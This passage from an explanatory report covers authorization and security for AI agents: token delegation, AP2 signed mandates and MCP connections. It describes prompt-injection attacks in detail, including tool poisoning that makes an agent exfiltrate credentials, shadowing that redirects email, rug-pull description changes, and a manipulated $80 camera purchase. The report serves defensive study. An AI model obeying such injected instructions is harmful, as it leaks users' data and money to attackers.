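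Under the rule, the support agent must hold permission to create refunds in order to pass it on, even though the company doesn't want an agent that reads strangers' email to make payments. The audience field solves this by limiting where the token works. The support agent's token contains the refund scope but works only at the billing agent, so the support agent can pass the permission on without being able to use it at the payment system.

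Deciding what the subtask needs is harder. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the agent's task into specific permissions, but their framework does not cover how. In the refund case, the model that plans the subtask has just read the stranger's email, so the stranger can influence what the model decides the subtask needs. The company can rely on the £100 limit, which an employee or administrator set in advance. It can rely on the £90 figure only if ordinary software took it from the order record.

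Plain scopes also handle amounts poorly, because they are labels whose meaning each service defines. *Transaction tokens*, which the OAuth working group is still drafting, handle them better. The company's software swaps an access token for one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount. According to Kasselman and colleagues, an attacker who steals such a token can't use it for another transaction or change the amount. The amount still has to be correct when the software issues the token.

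### Tokens that holders can narrow themselves

With token exchange, every hop requires a call to the authorization server. These calls matter little for a refund, but they matter more when an orchestrator starts dozens of subagents a minute or when the next agent belongs to another company. Some token formats let the holder add restrictions offline, without calling the server.

*Macaroons*, which a group of mostly Google researchers introduced in 2014, are tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. The issuer computes a cryptographic code from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, such as "order 2081 only", the holder uses the current code as the key for computing a new code from the restriction's text, then passes on the new code in place of the old one. Later holders can add restrictions the same way but can't remove any, because that would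 require working backwards to an earlier code. The payment system, which knows the secret key, recomputes the whole chain of codes and checks every restriction.

Biscuit, a newer open-source format, uses public-key signatures instead. Any system with the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit token, so the company doesn't have to share a secret with every service that accepts one. Biscuit tokens use a small logic language for their restrictions, which can express rules about amounts, times and resources.

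Both formats come close to the capabilities that Hardy proposed after the Tymshare incident, since the token carries the authority for a particular action. They guarantee that a derived token never allows more than its parent, but neither format requires the sender to restrict a token before passing it on. A deceived or careless support agent can pass on its full token, and no authorization server is involved that could refuse. A plain macaroon also doesn't show which agents held it, so the company needs another record of who acted. For a small company whose agents all use the same authorization server, token exchange is probably the simpler option.

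### Giving each agent its own identity

All of these schemes depend on reliably telling one agent from another. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning any running software that needs its own identity. They build on SPIFFE, an established system for identifying software inside companies, and on WIMSE, a related IETF effort.

The company gives each agent exactly one identifier that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://shop.example/billing-agent`. When the agent starts, a separate service checks where it is running and whether it is the software the company meant to deploy. If the checks pass, the service issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key, and repeats the process before the credential expires. The agent can then prove its identity with the key, which is much harder to steal from a log than a password.

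Workload identity would stop an outsider's program from posing as the support agent, but it wouldn't have stopped the refund attack, because the support agent did send that request. Workload identity checks the agent's code and environment, which a hostile email doesn't change.

### Depth limits and running totals

A company can also limit the length of a delegation chain. If every agent can pass work to three others, an orchestrator can reach 12 agents (3 + 9) within two hops and 120 (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) within four. Longer chains are harder to investigate, and each hop is another chance for an agent to pass on an untrusted claim as fact.

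RFC 8693 sets no maximum depth for delegation chains. The authorization server could count the nested actors in a token and refuse another exchange once the count reaches a set limit. A limit of two agents would be enough for refunds. Research or coding systems may need deeper chains, and if a company sets the limit too low, its developers may go back to giving one agent all the permissions.

Depth limits don't restrict how many subagents an agent can start. If the support agent starts ten billing subagents and gives each a £100 limit, every token complies with the narrowing rule, but together they can spend £1,000. Payments can add up in the same way when one agent receives 20 fraudulent requests in a day. Only a system that adds up payments across all tokens can enforce a total, so the payment system should keep a running sum for each employee, agent and day.

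### Revocation along the chain

If a company discovers a hostile email and cancels its support agent's token, its billing agent may already have exchanged that token for another. Under RFC 8693, the exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so cancelling the first doesn't cancel the second unless the company has added a way to do this.

Short expiry times limit the damage, but repeated token exchanges can extend access. If every token lasts five minutes after issue, an agent can exchange one just before it expires and gain another five minutes. Two further tokens could keep a chain working for almost ten minutes after the company cancels the original. If the authorization server never lets a new token outlast the one it was exchanged for, the whole chain ends within five minutes of the first token's issue. Tokens for overnight work are harder to contain because the standard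 allows *refresh tokens*, which let software obtain new access after the user has gone.

Services can also warn each other when a session has ended or an attacker may have a token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for this. Recipients must then stop using stored tokens and earlier decisions that are no longer valid. Another approach is to publish the status of tokens where any service can look it up. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a draft for this purpose, Token Status List, in its twentieth revision as of April 2026. Both methods work only if every service in the chain takes part, including those run by other companies, and neither recovers a refund that the bank has already paid.

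### Logs that lead back to the source

After a theft, the company has to find out which requests came from the same email. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for each log entry:

- the agent's identifier and the person or system it acted for
- the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
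- any later revocation and its cause

They also require logs that reveal tampering. If both agents and the payment system record the same linking identifier, an investigator can trace the refund from the bank back to the employee's session.

The required log fields don't identify the email that led the support agent to request a refund, so a complete set of logs for this attack would show an authorised employee, two authorised agents and a permitted payment. The company should also record the ticket number and the source of each important claim. An entry such as "manager's approval: customer's email, unverified" would help an investigator, and it might prevent the theft if the billing agent's software could read it before paying.

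### Standards in late 2026

Most of the components already exist, but the standards for combining them are unfinished. RFC 8693 has completed the IETF's full approval process. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* started as a proposal by six engineers, whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted it, and by September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a good deal before approval.

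Several individual drafts try to fill the gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards don't represent delegated actors consistently across token types. One company's authorization server might therefore record a chain in a form that another's can't interpret. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an Anthropic proposal, adapts the workload approach to platforms that host many agents for each customer. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) combines delegation over several hops with evidence of the user's consent. Some of these proposals overlap, and a company that builds on one now may have to change its system later.

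NIST is at an earlier stage, so companies that need rules today have to write their own. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, NIST asked whether it should demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. It invited comments until 2 April on this and other questions, including audit records and ways to limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.)

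### A deceived request within scope

Suppose the company limits refunds to £100, allows them only to the card that paid for the order, and has the authorization server check that the order belongs to the sender's account. A stranger can still try several requests.

| The email asks for | Relevant control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A £900 refund | The £100 limit | Refused |
| A £90 refund to a new account | Refunds only to the original card | Refused |
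| A refund on another customer's order | Match between sender and order | Refused |
| A £90 refund to the original card for a kettle that works perfectly | None | Paid |

These controls would have stopped the original attack, because the stranger wanted the money sent to a new account. They also force a genuine customer whose card has expired to wait for a member of staff. They reduce the average loss when an agent is deceived, but they don't make the agent harder to deceive.

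The last request gets through because the employee, both agents, the scope, the audience and the amount are all valid, as they would be in a genuine request. Only the claim about the kettle is false, and checking the token can't show whether a kettle works.

A false claim of approval is different because software could detect it if managers signed their approvals with a cryptographic key. A manager could sign a short statement that allows a refund of up to £90 on order 2081, to the original card, and is valid for one day. The billing agent's software would then check the signature and ignore any sentence about approval in the request. This kind of statement, called a *signed mandate*, is the central idea of a payment system that Google designed for shopping agents.

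### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI agent buy things for a user. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 uses signed records, called mandates, to show what the user authorised. One mandate covers the purchase and goes to the merchant, and another covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

If the user is present, they approve the final versions of both. The new version also supports purchases while the user is away:

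1. The user approves *open mandates*, which set limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. A separate program, which contains no language model, displays the terms and records the approval. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The user leaves. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
3. The agent signs *closed mandates* for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the items or the price.
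4. The merchant and the provider that releases the payment credentials check the signatures, the hash and the user's limits.

Each closed mandate can be used only once. An open mandate can cover several purchases if the user allowed that, but their total must stay within the budget. This AP2 rule addresses the problem of many small payments that each obey their own limit but together add up to too much.

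Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment, assuming no added defences. Because no complete public deployment existed, they built their own test system and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight.

In the most relevant attack, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. A subagent should have alerted the user, but an earlier update had changed its instructions to accept differences that seemed justified. The approval screen describes the $80 as headroom for checkout. The user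 agrees, and the seller charges $80 for the same camera without any forgery or invalid signature.

Aviv and colleagues conclude that a valid signature alone doesn't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The camera attack supports this, though it needed a malicious seller, a badly changed subagent and a user who accepted the on-screen explanation. The paper doesn't report how often people would accept it. The researchers propose that the approval program reject any maximum above the user's own limit. Ordinary software can do this easily, as long as the $50 limit reaches it by a route the agent can't alter.

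In another demonstration, the signature does not cover the risk data. A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent, which attaches a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. Google's reference code sends this data alongside the signed mandate in an editable field, and no recipient checks where it came from. The payment companies rely on it and skip the real check. Requiring an authorised source to sign the risk data would fix this.

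The remaining demonstrations also exploit gaps around the mandates. In one, a shopping agent accepts a look-alike web address that differs by one character, and the purchase falls back to the first version of AP2, which lacks the newer protection against reused mandates. In another, a credential provider stores payment tokens for many merchants without recording which merchant each belongs to. A dishonest merchant collects a rival's token, and the log records only that the shared platform issued it. In the fifth, two merchants' agents share a set of tools. The provider identifies callers by their connection instead of their role, so one merchant can use functions reserved for the provider.

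Only ten of the 48 threats, and two of the eight rated high, involve an attacker manipulating what a mandate means. Most of the others involve stolen keys, untrustworthy software, mixed-up records or missing evidence, which security teams already know how to address. The counts depend on how the researchers divided up the threats and don't show how common each kind of attack will be, but they suggest that a company adopting signed mandates will have plenty of conventional security work to do.

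Careful implementation does not stop an agent from making a bad choice within its limits. Aviv and colleagues cite a study of the first version of AP2 by Debi and colleagues, who found that hostile text in an AP2-style shopping agent changed the product ranking and exposed user data despite the signed mandates. If a user authorises a kettle for up to £60, an attacker who controls the ranking can get the agent to buy a poor one for £58. The user could prevent this by specifying the exact model and seller in the mandate, but they would then have to do most of the shopping themselves.

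## How MCP connections expose an agent

The support agent's fourth extension is a connection to the courier's MCP server, which can look up parcels when customers ask where they are, as they often do. Until now, the company has written the description of every tool its agent could use. Once the company connects the server, text written by the courier also enters the agent's context window, often before anyone has asked about a parcel.

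### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, defines three parts of each connection. The *host* is the application that runs the model, here the support agent's harness. The *server* is a program that offers tools and data, such as the courier's tracking service. For each server, the host creates a *client*, a component that communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026) schedules the next release of the specification for 30 March 2027.

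According to the Model Context Protocol project's overview, a *local* server runs on the user's machine and typically serves one client. A *remote* server runs elsewhere and typically serves many. A malicious local server can damage the machine it runs on, while a remote server's operator can change it without the user installing anything.

MCP's design requires the host to prevent each server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. This limits what each server receives directly, but the model reads text from every server in a single context window and generates the requests sent to each one. A server can therefore still get another server's data by returning text that instructs the model to fetch it and pass it on.

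### How a tool's text reaches the model

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange between client and server. With the host's part added, it runs like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool.
3. The host puts the definitions into the context window.
4. The model proposes a call, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
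5. The server returns a result, which the host adds to the context window.

The courier's definition of its tracking tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Get the current location of a parcel",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "parcel_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number on the shipping label"
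      }
    },
    "required": ["parcel_number"]
  }
}
```

The courier writes all of this, including the description of the parcel number, and writes or passes on everything in the result, so the company controls none of the wording.

A tool's definition can also include *annotations*, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. Some hosts use them to decide whether to ask the user before a call. Under the specification, clients must not trust annotations from untrusted servers, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Contributors to the protocol made this point in March on its official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

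The specification recommends passing errors from failed calls to the model so that it can correct itself, which helps when a customer mistypes a parcel number. A malicious server could send fake error messages the same way, like the ones that led the agents that Triedman and colleagues tested to run an attacker's code.

### Tool poisoning

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's name, description or parameters. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term on 1 April 2025 in its *MCP Security Notification*, which demonstrated the attack on the coding agent Cursor.

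The researchers built a malicious server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read two private files and send their contents to the server in an extra parameter, while distracting the user with an explanation of the arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. One file was a type that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the key.

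The support agent can't read files, so this exact attack would fail. But a poisoned tracking tool could request the customer's full record in a `notes` field, supposedly to confirm the delivery address. The employee who later checks the draft would see a correct answer about the parcel and might never see the tool call that contained the record.

A poisoned tool description gives an attacker two advantages over a hostile email. The agent reads the email while handling one ticket, but it reads the description in every session while the server stays connected, so 200 tickets give the attacker 200 chances. The description is also harder to filter, because its purpose is to tell the model how to use the tool. "Include the customer's postcode" would look odd in a complaint about a kettle but normal in the description of a tracking tool.

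Invariant Labs published individual demonstrations and didn't report how often the attack succeeded. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, and ten days later it launched a scanner for poisoned tools (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). The demonstrations still show that the attack worked on a popular product at the time. Newer models resist prompt injection much better in general, but that may not carry over to tool descriptions. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, for example, attacks on agents with business tools arrived in the data the tools returned. A company that wants to know how its own model handles a poisoned description would have to test the model on one.

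### Descriptions that change after approval

Some hosts ask the user to approve a server's tools only once, at installation. The server's operator can then change a tool's description, which Invariant Labs calls a *rug pull*. The specification lets a server's list of tools change over time, which is useful if, for example, the courier wants to add a tool for claims. The server should then notify any client that has subscribed to such changes, and the client fetches the new list. The specification's diagram of this exchange doesn't show the user approving the new descriptions.

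The change can also take effect quickly. A server can set how long a client may keep a copy of the list, and the specification's example is five minutes. A host that follows such a limit could load a new description a few minutes after an employee approved the old one.

Local servers give users slightly more protection than remote ones. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a remote server's operator can change its descriptions at will or on a timer, while changes to a local server reach users only through a package update. Users could inspect the update before installing it, but Schneider thinks few do.

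The July specification also says that a server mustn't offer different tools to different connections, though it may vary the list according to the caller's permissions. An employee who reviews the courier's tools with a test account might therefore see a different list from the one the agent receives, even if the courier is honest. A malicious server can ignore the rule.

### When one server changes the use of another

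Invariant Labs ran a second test on Cursor, this time connecting a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered the adding tool. The tool's description now included a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this attack *shadowing*.

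The agent only had to read the malicious tool's description, not call the tool. The user would see only the trusted email tool running, and the wrong address appeared only in the details of that call. If the malicious server had also changed the tool's description after approval, a review at installation would have found nothing.

Shadowing makes even an unused connection risky. The company might stop using the courier but leave its server connected. If the host still loads that server's descriptions, they can affect how the agent writes refund requests or looks up customers. Protocol-level isolation between servers doesn't prevent this, because the malicious server never contacts the email server and the model carries out the attack with permissions the user gave it for another purpose.

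### Hostile text in an honest tool's results

Even a trustworthy MCP server can return text written by a stranger, just as a shop's own database of reviews can. The courier's server might return a delivery note, for example, and anyone who sends a parcel can write one.

The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes one such demonstration, in which researchers put hostile instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through an MCP calendar server, and it also had a tool that could run code on the user's machine. The post calls the code tool the linchpin of the attack. MCP made it easier to give the agent both tools, but a single injected instruction could make any agent that can run arbitrary commands leak data, whether the command tool came through MCP or was part of the host.

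The closest measurement of this weakness is the 4.8% success rate against agents with business tools in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

### Websites that bring their own tools

WebMCP extends the idea to the browser by letting a website describe its functions as tools, which an agent in the visitor's browser can call instead of clicking through the page. Chrome for Developers (2026) warned of two kinds of attack in its June guide for developers of such agents. *Malicious manifests*, the guide's term for tool poisoning, are tool definitions with hidden instructions. *Contaminated outputs*, its term for hostile results, are results in which an otherwise trustworthy site passes on hostile text, for example from user comments.

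WebMCP could be riskier than ordinary MCP for two reasons. A company normally chooses which servers to connect, but a browsing agent can meet new tool descriptions whenever it opens a page, so nobody can vet them first. The agent may also act as the user. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, slides for a web standards discussion, Huang (2025) assumed that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser, know their browsing history and even payment details, and draw on several websites at once. If a user has logged in to their bank in one tab, a tool description on a discount site could be written to steer an agent that has access to both.

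Chrome acknowledges in its guidance that some of these risks exist without WebMCP. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that, according to the guidance, agents already encounter hostile text on ordinary pages, and browser extensions with the right permissions can already manipulate a page. Chrome also warns that tools that only read data can reveal information about the user.

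### Lookalike and compromised servers

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and users often want one before the service itself provides it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't add calendar tools to their chatbots until April and August 2025, respectively. The unofficial server may have been harmless, but its early users had to trust a stranger's code with their calendars.

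The names of a server and its tools don't reliably show who runs it. Under the specification, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that hosts tell these tools apart by adding a prefix other than the server's own name, which another server may share. A lookalike server can copy both the courier's name and its tool's name, and a careless host might send it customers' details.

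Of the 78 million downloads Stein counted, 45 million were of servers that two popular lists mark as published by registered companies. The other 33 million, about 42%, suggest how much people rely on unofficial servers, though many of these are presumably ordinary open-source projects. Ox Security's 22% doesn't measure how common malicious servers are overall, because it refers only to servers the company had already flagged as suspicious.

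An official server can also become malicious if an attacker takes over the maintainer's account or the machine running it. Invariant Labs compares this to attacks on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, where attackers have uploaded packages and added harmful code later. MCP servers distributed as packages carry the same risk, and they can also be exploited without harmful code if an attacker is able to change a tool's description.

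### Tokens sent to the wrong place

A server that works with private data usually needs a credential for the system behind it. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers rely on API keys that users paste in and on long-lived refresh tokens. Kasselman and colleagues reject using such keys for agents.

In *token passthrough*, a server accepts a token that wasn't issued for it and forwards it unchanged to the system behind it. Suppose the shop runs an MCP server in front of its order system. The server should accept only tokens that name it as their audience. If it accepts any valid company token, a thief can steal one from the newsletter tool and present it to the server. The order system may treat the token as already checked and return the orders. Its logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes the theft harder to investigate. Model Context Protocol's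 *Security Best Practices* notes that the specification forbids token passthrough, but the ban protects only users whose servers comply.

Schneider points out that MCP doesn't inherently pass on which user started a request. Even a carefully built server with access to every customer's orders could therefore use that access for anyone, much as the Tymshare compiler used its own permissions for a user who lacked them.

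The July release created a new version of this problem by removing sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, each request is now independent of the others. If the courier's server has to keep track of a half-finished claim, it gives the model an identifier, called a *handle*, which the model includes in later calls. If the server doesn't check who is presenting the handle, anyone who obtains or guesses it can open another person's claim.

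On servers without a login, the handle is the only proof of access, so it works as a bearer token. It also sits in the context window, where a prompt injection could lead the model to reveal it. Keeping it there conflicts with Kasselman and colleagues' rule that credentials should stay out of the model's reach. The specification recommends long, random handles that expire. These are harder to guess, but the model can still leak them.

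### The confused deputy in a proxy server

Some MCP servers are *proxies*, which connect many clients to another company's service and use a single identity there for all of them. Model Context Protocol's security guidance explains how an attacker can exploit this to reach a user's account. With a file-storage service, the attack would run as follows:

1. An employee connects a genuine client through the proxy and approves access to their files. The storage service saves a cookie in the employee's browser that records approval for the proxy's identity.
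2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, and gives their own web address as the destination for the login code.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The employee clicks the link. The storage service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy and skips the approval screen.
5. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and opens the employee's files.

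The attack works only if the proxy lets new clients register themselves and doesn't ask the user to approve each one. The proxy then becomes a confused deputy, because it uses an approval meant for one client on behalf of another. None of the five steps involves a language model, so even a model that resists every injection wouldn't prevent the attack. A security team that tests only the agent's response to hostile text would miss this flaw.

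### Servers that run commands on the host

A local server is a program that normally runs with the same permissions as the application that started it. According to the guidance, an attacker can abuse this by hiding a harmful command in the configuration that starts the server, putting harmful code in the server itself, or using a web page to reach an insecure server that the user has left running. In Cisco's attack on Claude Code, a package's installation script used the same kind of access to rewrite the agent's memory files. In all these cases, the attacker can run code without first manipulating the model.

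Remote servers can attack the user's machine as well. During a login, the server supplies a web address for the client to open. A badly written client may pass that address to the machine's command line, which can run a maliciously crafted address as a command. The server can also supply addresses inside the company's network, so that the client contacts systems that outsiders can't reach.

The redirect flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases was similar. Much of the work of securing MCP is avoiding such familiar web mistakes in new software.

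### What 177,000 tools can do

The damage a hijacked connection can do depends on the tools it provides. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. He found 73,338 possible servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He then removed duplicates and unpopular projects and used a language model to discard entries that weren't servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

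Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they do. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. Stein also obtained download counts for 3,854 of the servers.

| Type of tool | Examples | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the web, reading a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Calculating, planning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
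| Action | Editing files, sending email, making payments | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools, which change something outside the model, make up only about a third of published tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools support work of medium importance, but the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

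Downloads are a rough measure of use. A developer may install a server and never call it, and an agent may call a remote server thousands of times without downloading anything. Stein also credits each download equally to every tool on the server, so a server with nine reading tools and one that deletes files adds to both categories even if nobody deletes a file. In addition, 90% of server downloads are in software and IT. The trend is therefore better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what an average company's agent does.

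The study can't show how many tools are malicious, because Stein took the tools from each project's public documentation, which may not match what a running server sends to the model. He also didn't follow changes to individual servers, so his data can't show how often descriptions change after approval.

His categories also don't separate safe tools from dangerous ones. Web search, for example, counts as perception, but a search query can send a customer's phone number outside the company. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to send data to the attacker.

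### Counting the routes out

For theft, it matters more whether a tool can read private data or send data outside. Suppose the support agent can read private data with four tools, which cover customer records, orders, the mailbox and shared documents. Three other tools send something outside: one sends email, one searches the web, and the courier's tool sends its input to the courier. An injected instruction can pair any reading tool with any sending tool, so the number of possible leakage routes is

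4 × 3 = 12

If the company adds a translation service that runs on a third party's servers, the service becomes a fourth tool that can send data out. Data from each of the four private sources could leave through it, so this one connection adds four routes.

| Change to the original seven tools | Reading tools | Sending tools | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Add a tool that only sends | 4 | 4 | 16 |
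| Add a tool that only reads | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Add a tool that does both | 5 | 4 | 20 |

A tool that both reads and sends adds the most routes. In this case it adds eight, one of which uses only that tool. A browser logged in to the company's accounts is one such tool, and Stein found that general-purpose tools like browsers are a growing share of downloads.

The count of routes leaves out how hostile text gets in. Soon after Invariant Labs' demonstrations, Willison warned that MCP makes it easy to combine all three parts of the lethal trifecta, one of which is hostile text. If that text can arrive through either the inbox or a delivery note, the 12 routes become 24 combinations of entry, source and exit. A shadowing attack adds another entry point without adding a route, because a poisoned tool description can make the agent misuse tools it already has.

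An agent with 12 routes isn't 12 times as likely to leak as an agent with one, because an attacker could try several routes with the same email and needs only one to work. The routes also differ in how much harm they can cause. Leaking the shared price list to a search engine matters much less than emailing customer records to a stranger.

A review of individual servers would miss the four new routes. The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog argues that risk belongs to the whole session, since the safety of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do. A reviewer who examined only the translation service would see a tool that translates text and has no access to customer data. The reviewer would find the routes only by also checking what the support agent could already read.

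## Controls for MCP connections

The company wants its support agent to track parcels without letting the courier's server, or anyone who can send text through it, steer the agent. MCP's rules mainly govern who may connect and with what permissions. The company has to add most of the controls on what the model reads and what it does next.

### What the specification requires and recommends

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, but only when the words are capitalized. Most of the requirements in its rules for tool calls apply to servers.

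| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Servers validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | Clients show the inputs and ask the user before sensitive calls |
| Tool results | Servers sanitise their output | Clients check results before the model reads them |
| Human approval | Nothing | A person can always refuse a call |
| Records | Nothing | Clients log tool use |

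This division of duties between server and client protects against careless servers better than malicious ones. A malicious server will not sanitise its output as required, and a client can comply with the specification without checking the output it receives.

User consent is an even weaker requirement. Model Context Protocol's overview of the specification says hosts "must" obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case, so by the document's own definition it isn't binding. The overview also says MCP can't enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety at the protocol level. A server that receives a call can't reliably tell whether a person approved it.

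### Authorization, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Its rules cover servers that clients reach over HTTP, the standard web protocol. Local servers often use *stdio*, a direct channel between two programs on one machine. Servers that use stdio should take their credentials from that machine's environment.

Suppose the courier requires a login. The connection would then work like this:

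1. The client contacts the courier's server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply names the scope the client needs, `parcels:read`, and helps the client find the right authorization server.
2. The client opens the employee's browser at that authorization server. The request names the courier's MCP server as the system that will receive the token.
3. The employee approves, and the authorization server returns a one-time code.
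4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also presents a secret that it created before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the courier's server checks that the token is meant for that server.

The specification bans token passthrough, so a courier's MCP server that needs data from a customs service has to get a separate token from that service's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it. Otherwise, the MCP server needs another way to confirm that a token was issued for it.

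Proxy servers must meet an extra requirement because an attacker's client can otherwise reuse an approval that the user gave to a genuine client. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires a proxy to record which clients each user has approved and check that record before it contacts the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the login code. In the file-storage attack described earlier, the employee would then see a request from an unfamiliar client instead of no request. An attacker can choose a reassuring name for the client, so the address is a better indication of whether the request is genuine.

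Clients should start with narrow scopes and ask for more when they need them. If the support agent tries to open a claim for a lost parcel, the courier's server refuses the request and names the missing scope, for example `claims:write`. The client then requests a new token with that scope, a process the specification calls *step-up authorization*.

Two details weaken this in practice. If the server's first reply names no scope, the client requests every scope the server lists. The reason given in the guidance is that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user decide. The client also keeps its earlier scopes when it adds a new one, so permissions accumulate. After handling one lost parcel, the support agent could still hold `claims:write` while reading every later email, unless the company starts again with the narrow scope.

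### Changes from 2025 to July 2026

MCP introduced its first authorization framework in March 2025. The June 2025 version required clients to name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens that work elsewhere. In November 2025, MCP added step-by-step requests for scopes.

Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026 includes three more authorization measures:

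- **Checking who answered.** A client may deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one can trick it into handing over a login code from an honest one. The client must now record which authorization server it expects and compare that with the name in the reply. This works only if the honest server includes its name, which is still a recommendation.
- **Separate credentials.** A client must not reuse the credentials that one authorization server gave it at another.
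- **A new way to register clients.** The old method let any client register itself on the spot, which the proxy attack exploits. The preferred method identifies a client by a web address that its developer controls. It can't prove which program on a laptop is receiving the login code, so an impostor running locally can still claim to be a known client.

The old registration method still works for now, and the project promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have adopted the newer rules. A company needs to know which version each of its servers follows, because a server that "supports MCP authorization" could be following any of four sets of rules.

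The July release also removed sessions. Akamai's researchers say the release eliminated protocol session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. They also see new openings for abuse in the handles that replaced sessions, the interactive interfaces that servers can display, and long-running background tasks.

### The NSA's information sheet

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, names eight weaknesses in MCP's design and use. It predates the July release, so the last column compares each weakness with the current rules.

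| Weakness | The NSA's concern | Current specification |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Many products omit login checks, or don't separate permission to read from permission to delete | Authorization is still optional |
| Insecure serialization | Structured messages can carry code or hidden prompts, often with little checking | Servers must validate inputs; clients should check results |
| Approval workflows | A server that the user has already approved can gain new functions without asking again | Human approval is still a recommendation |
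| Tokens and sessions | Attackers can replay messages or take over sessions | Sessions are gone; short-lived tokens are a recommendation |
| Misconfiguration | Developers reuse a simple server, such as one for weather, with sensitive data | Left to whoever runs the server |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Agents interpret the same request differently depending on its history | Largely outside the protocol |
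| Audit logs | Many products log little or nothing | Clients should log tool use |
| Denial of service | Floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks exhaust a server | Servers must limit the rate of calls |

The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose projects that still have active maintainers, audit their code, and run servers locally where possible.
2. Separate tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed destinations.
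3. Check every parameter against a schema, an expected range and the context of the call.
4. Isolate each tool and give it minimal permissions.
5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
6. Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and filter it.
7. Log every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of servers and their versions, and patch known flaws.
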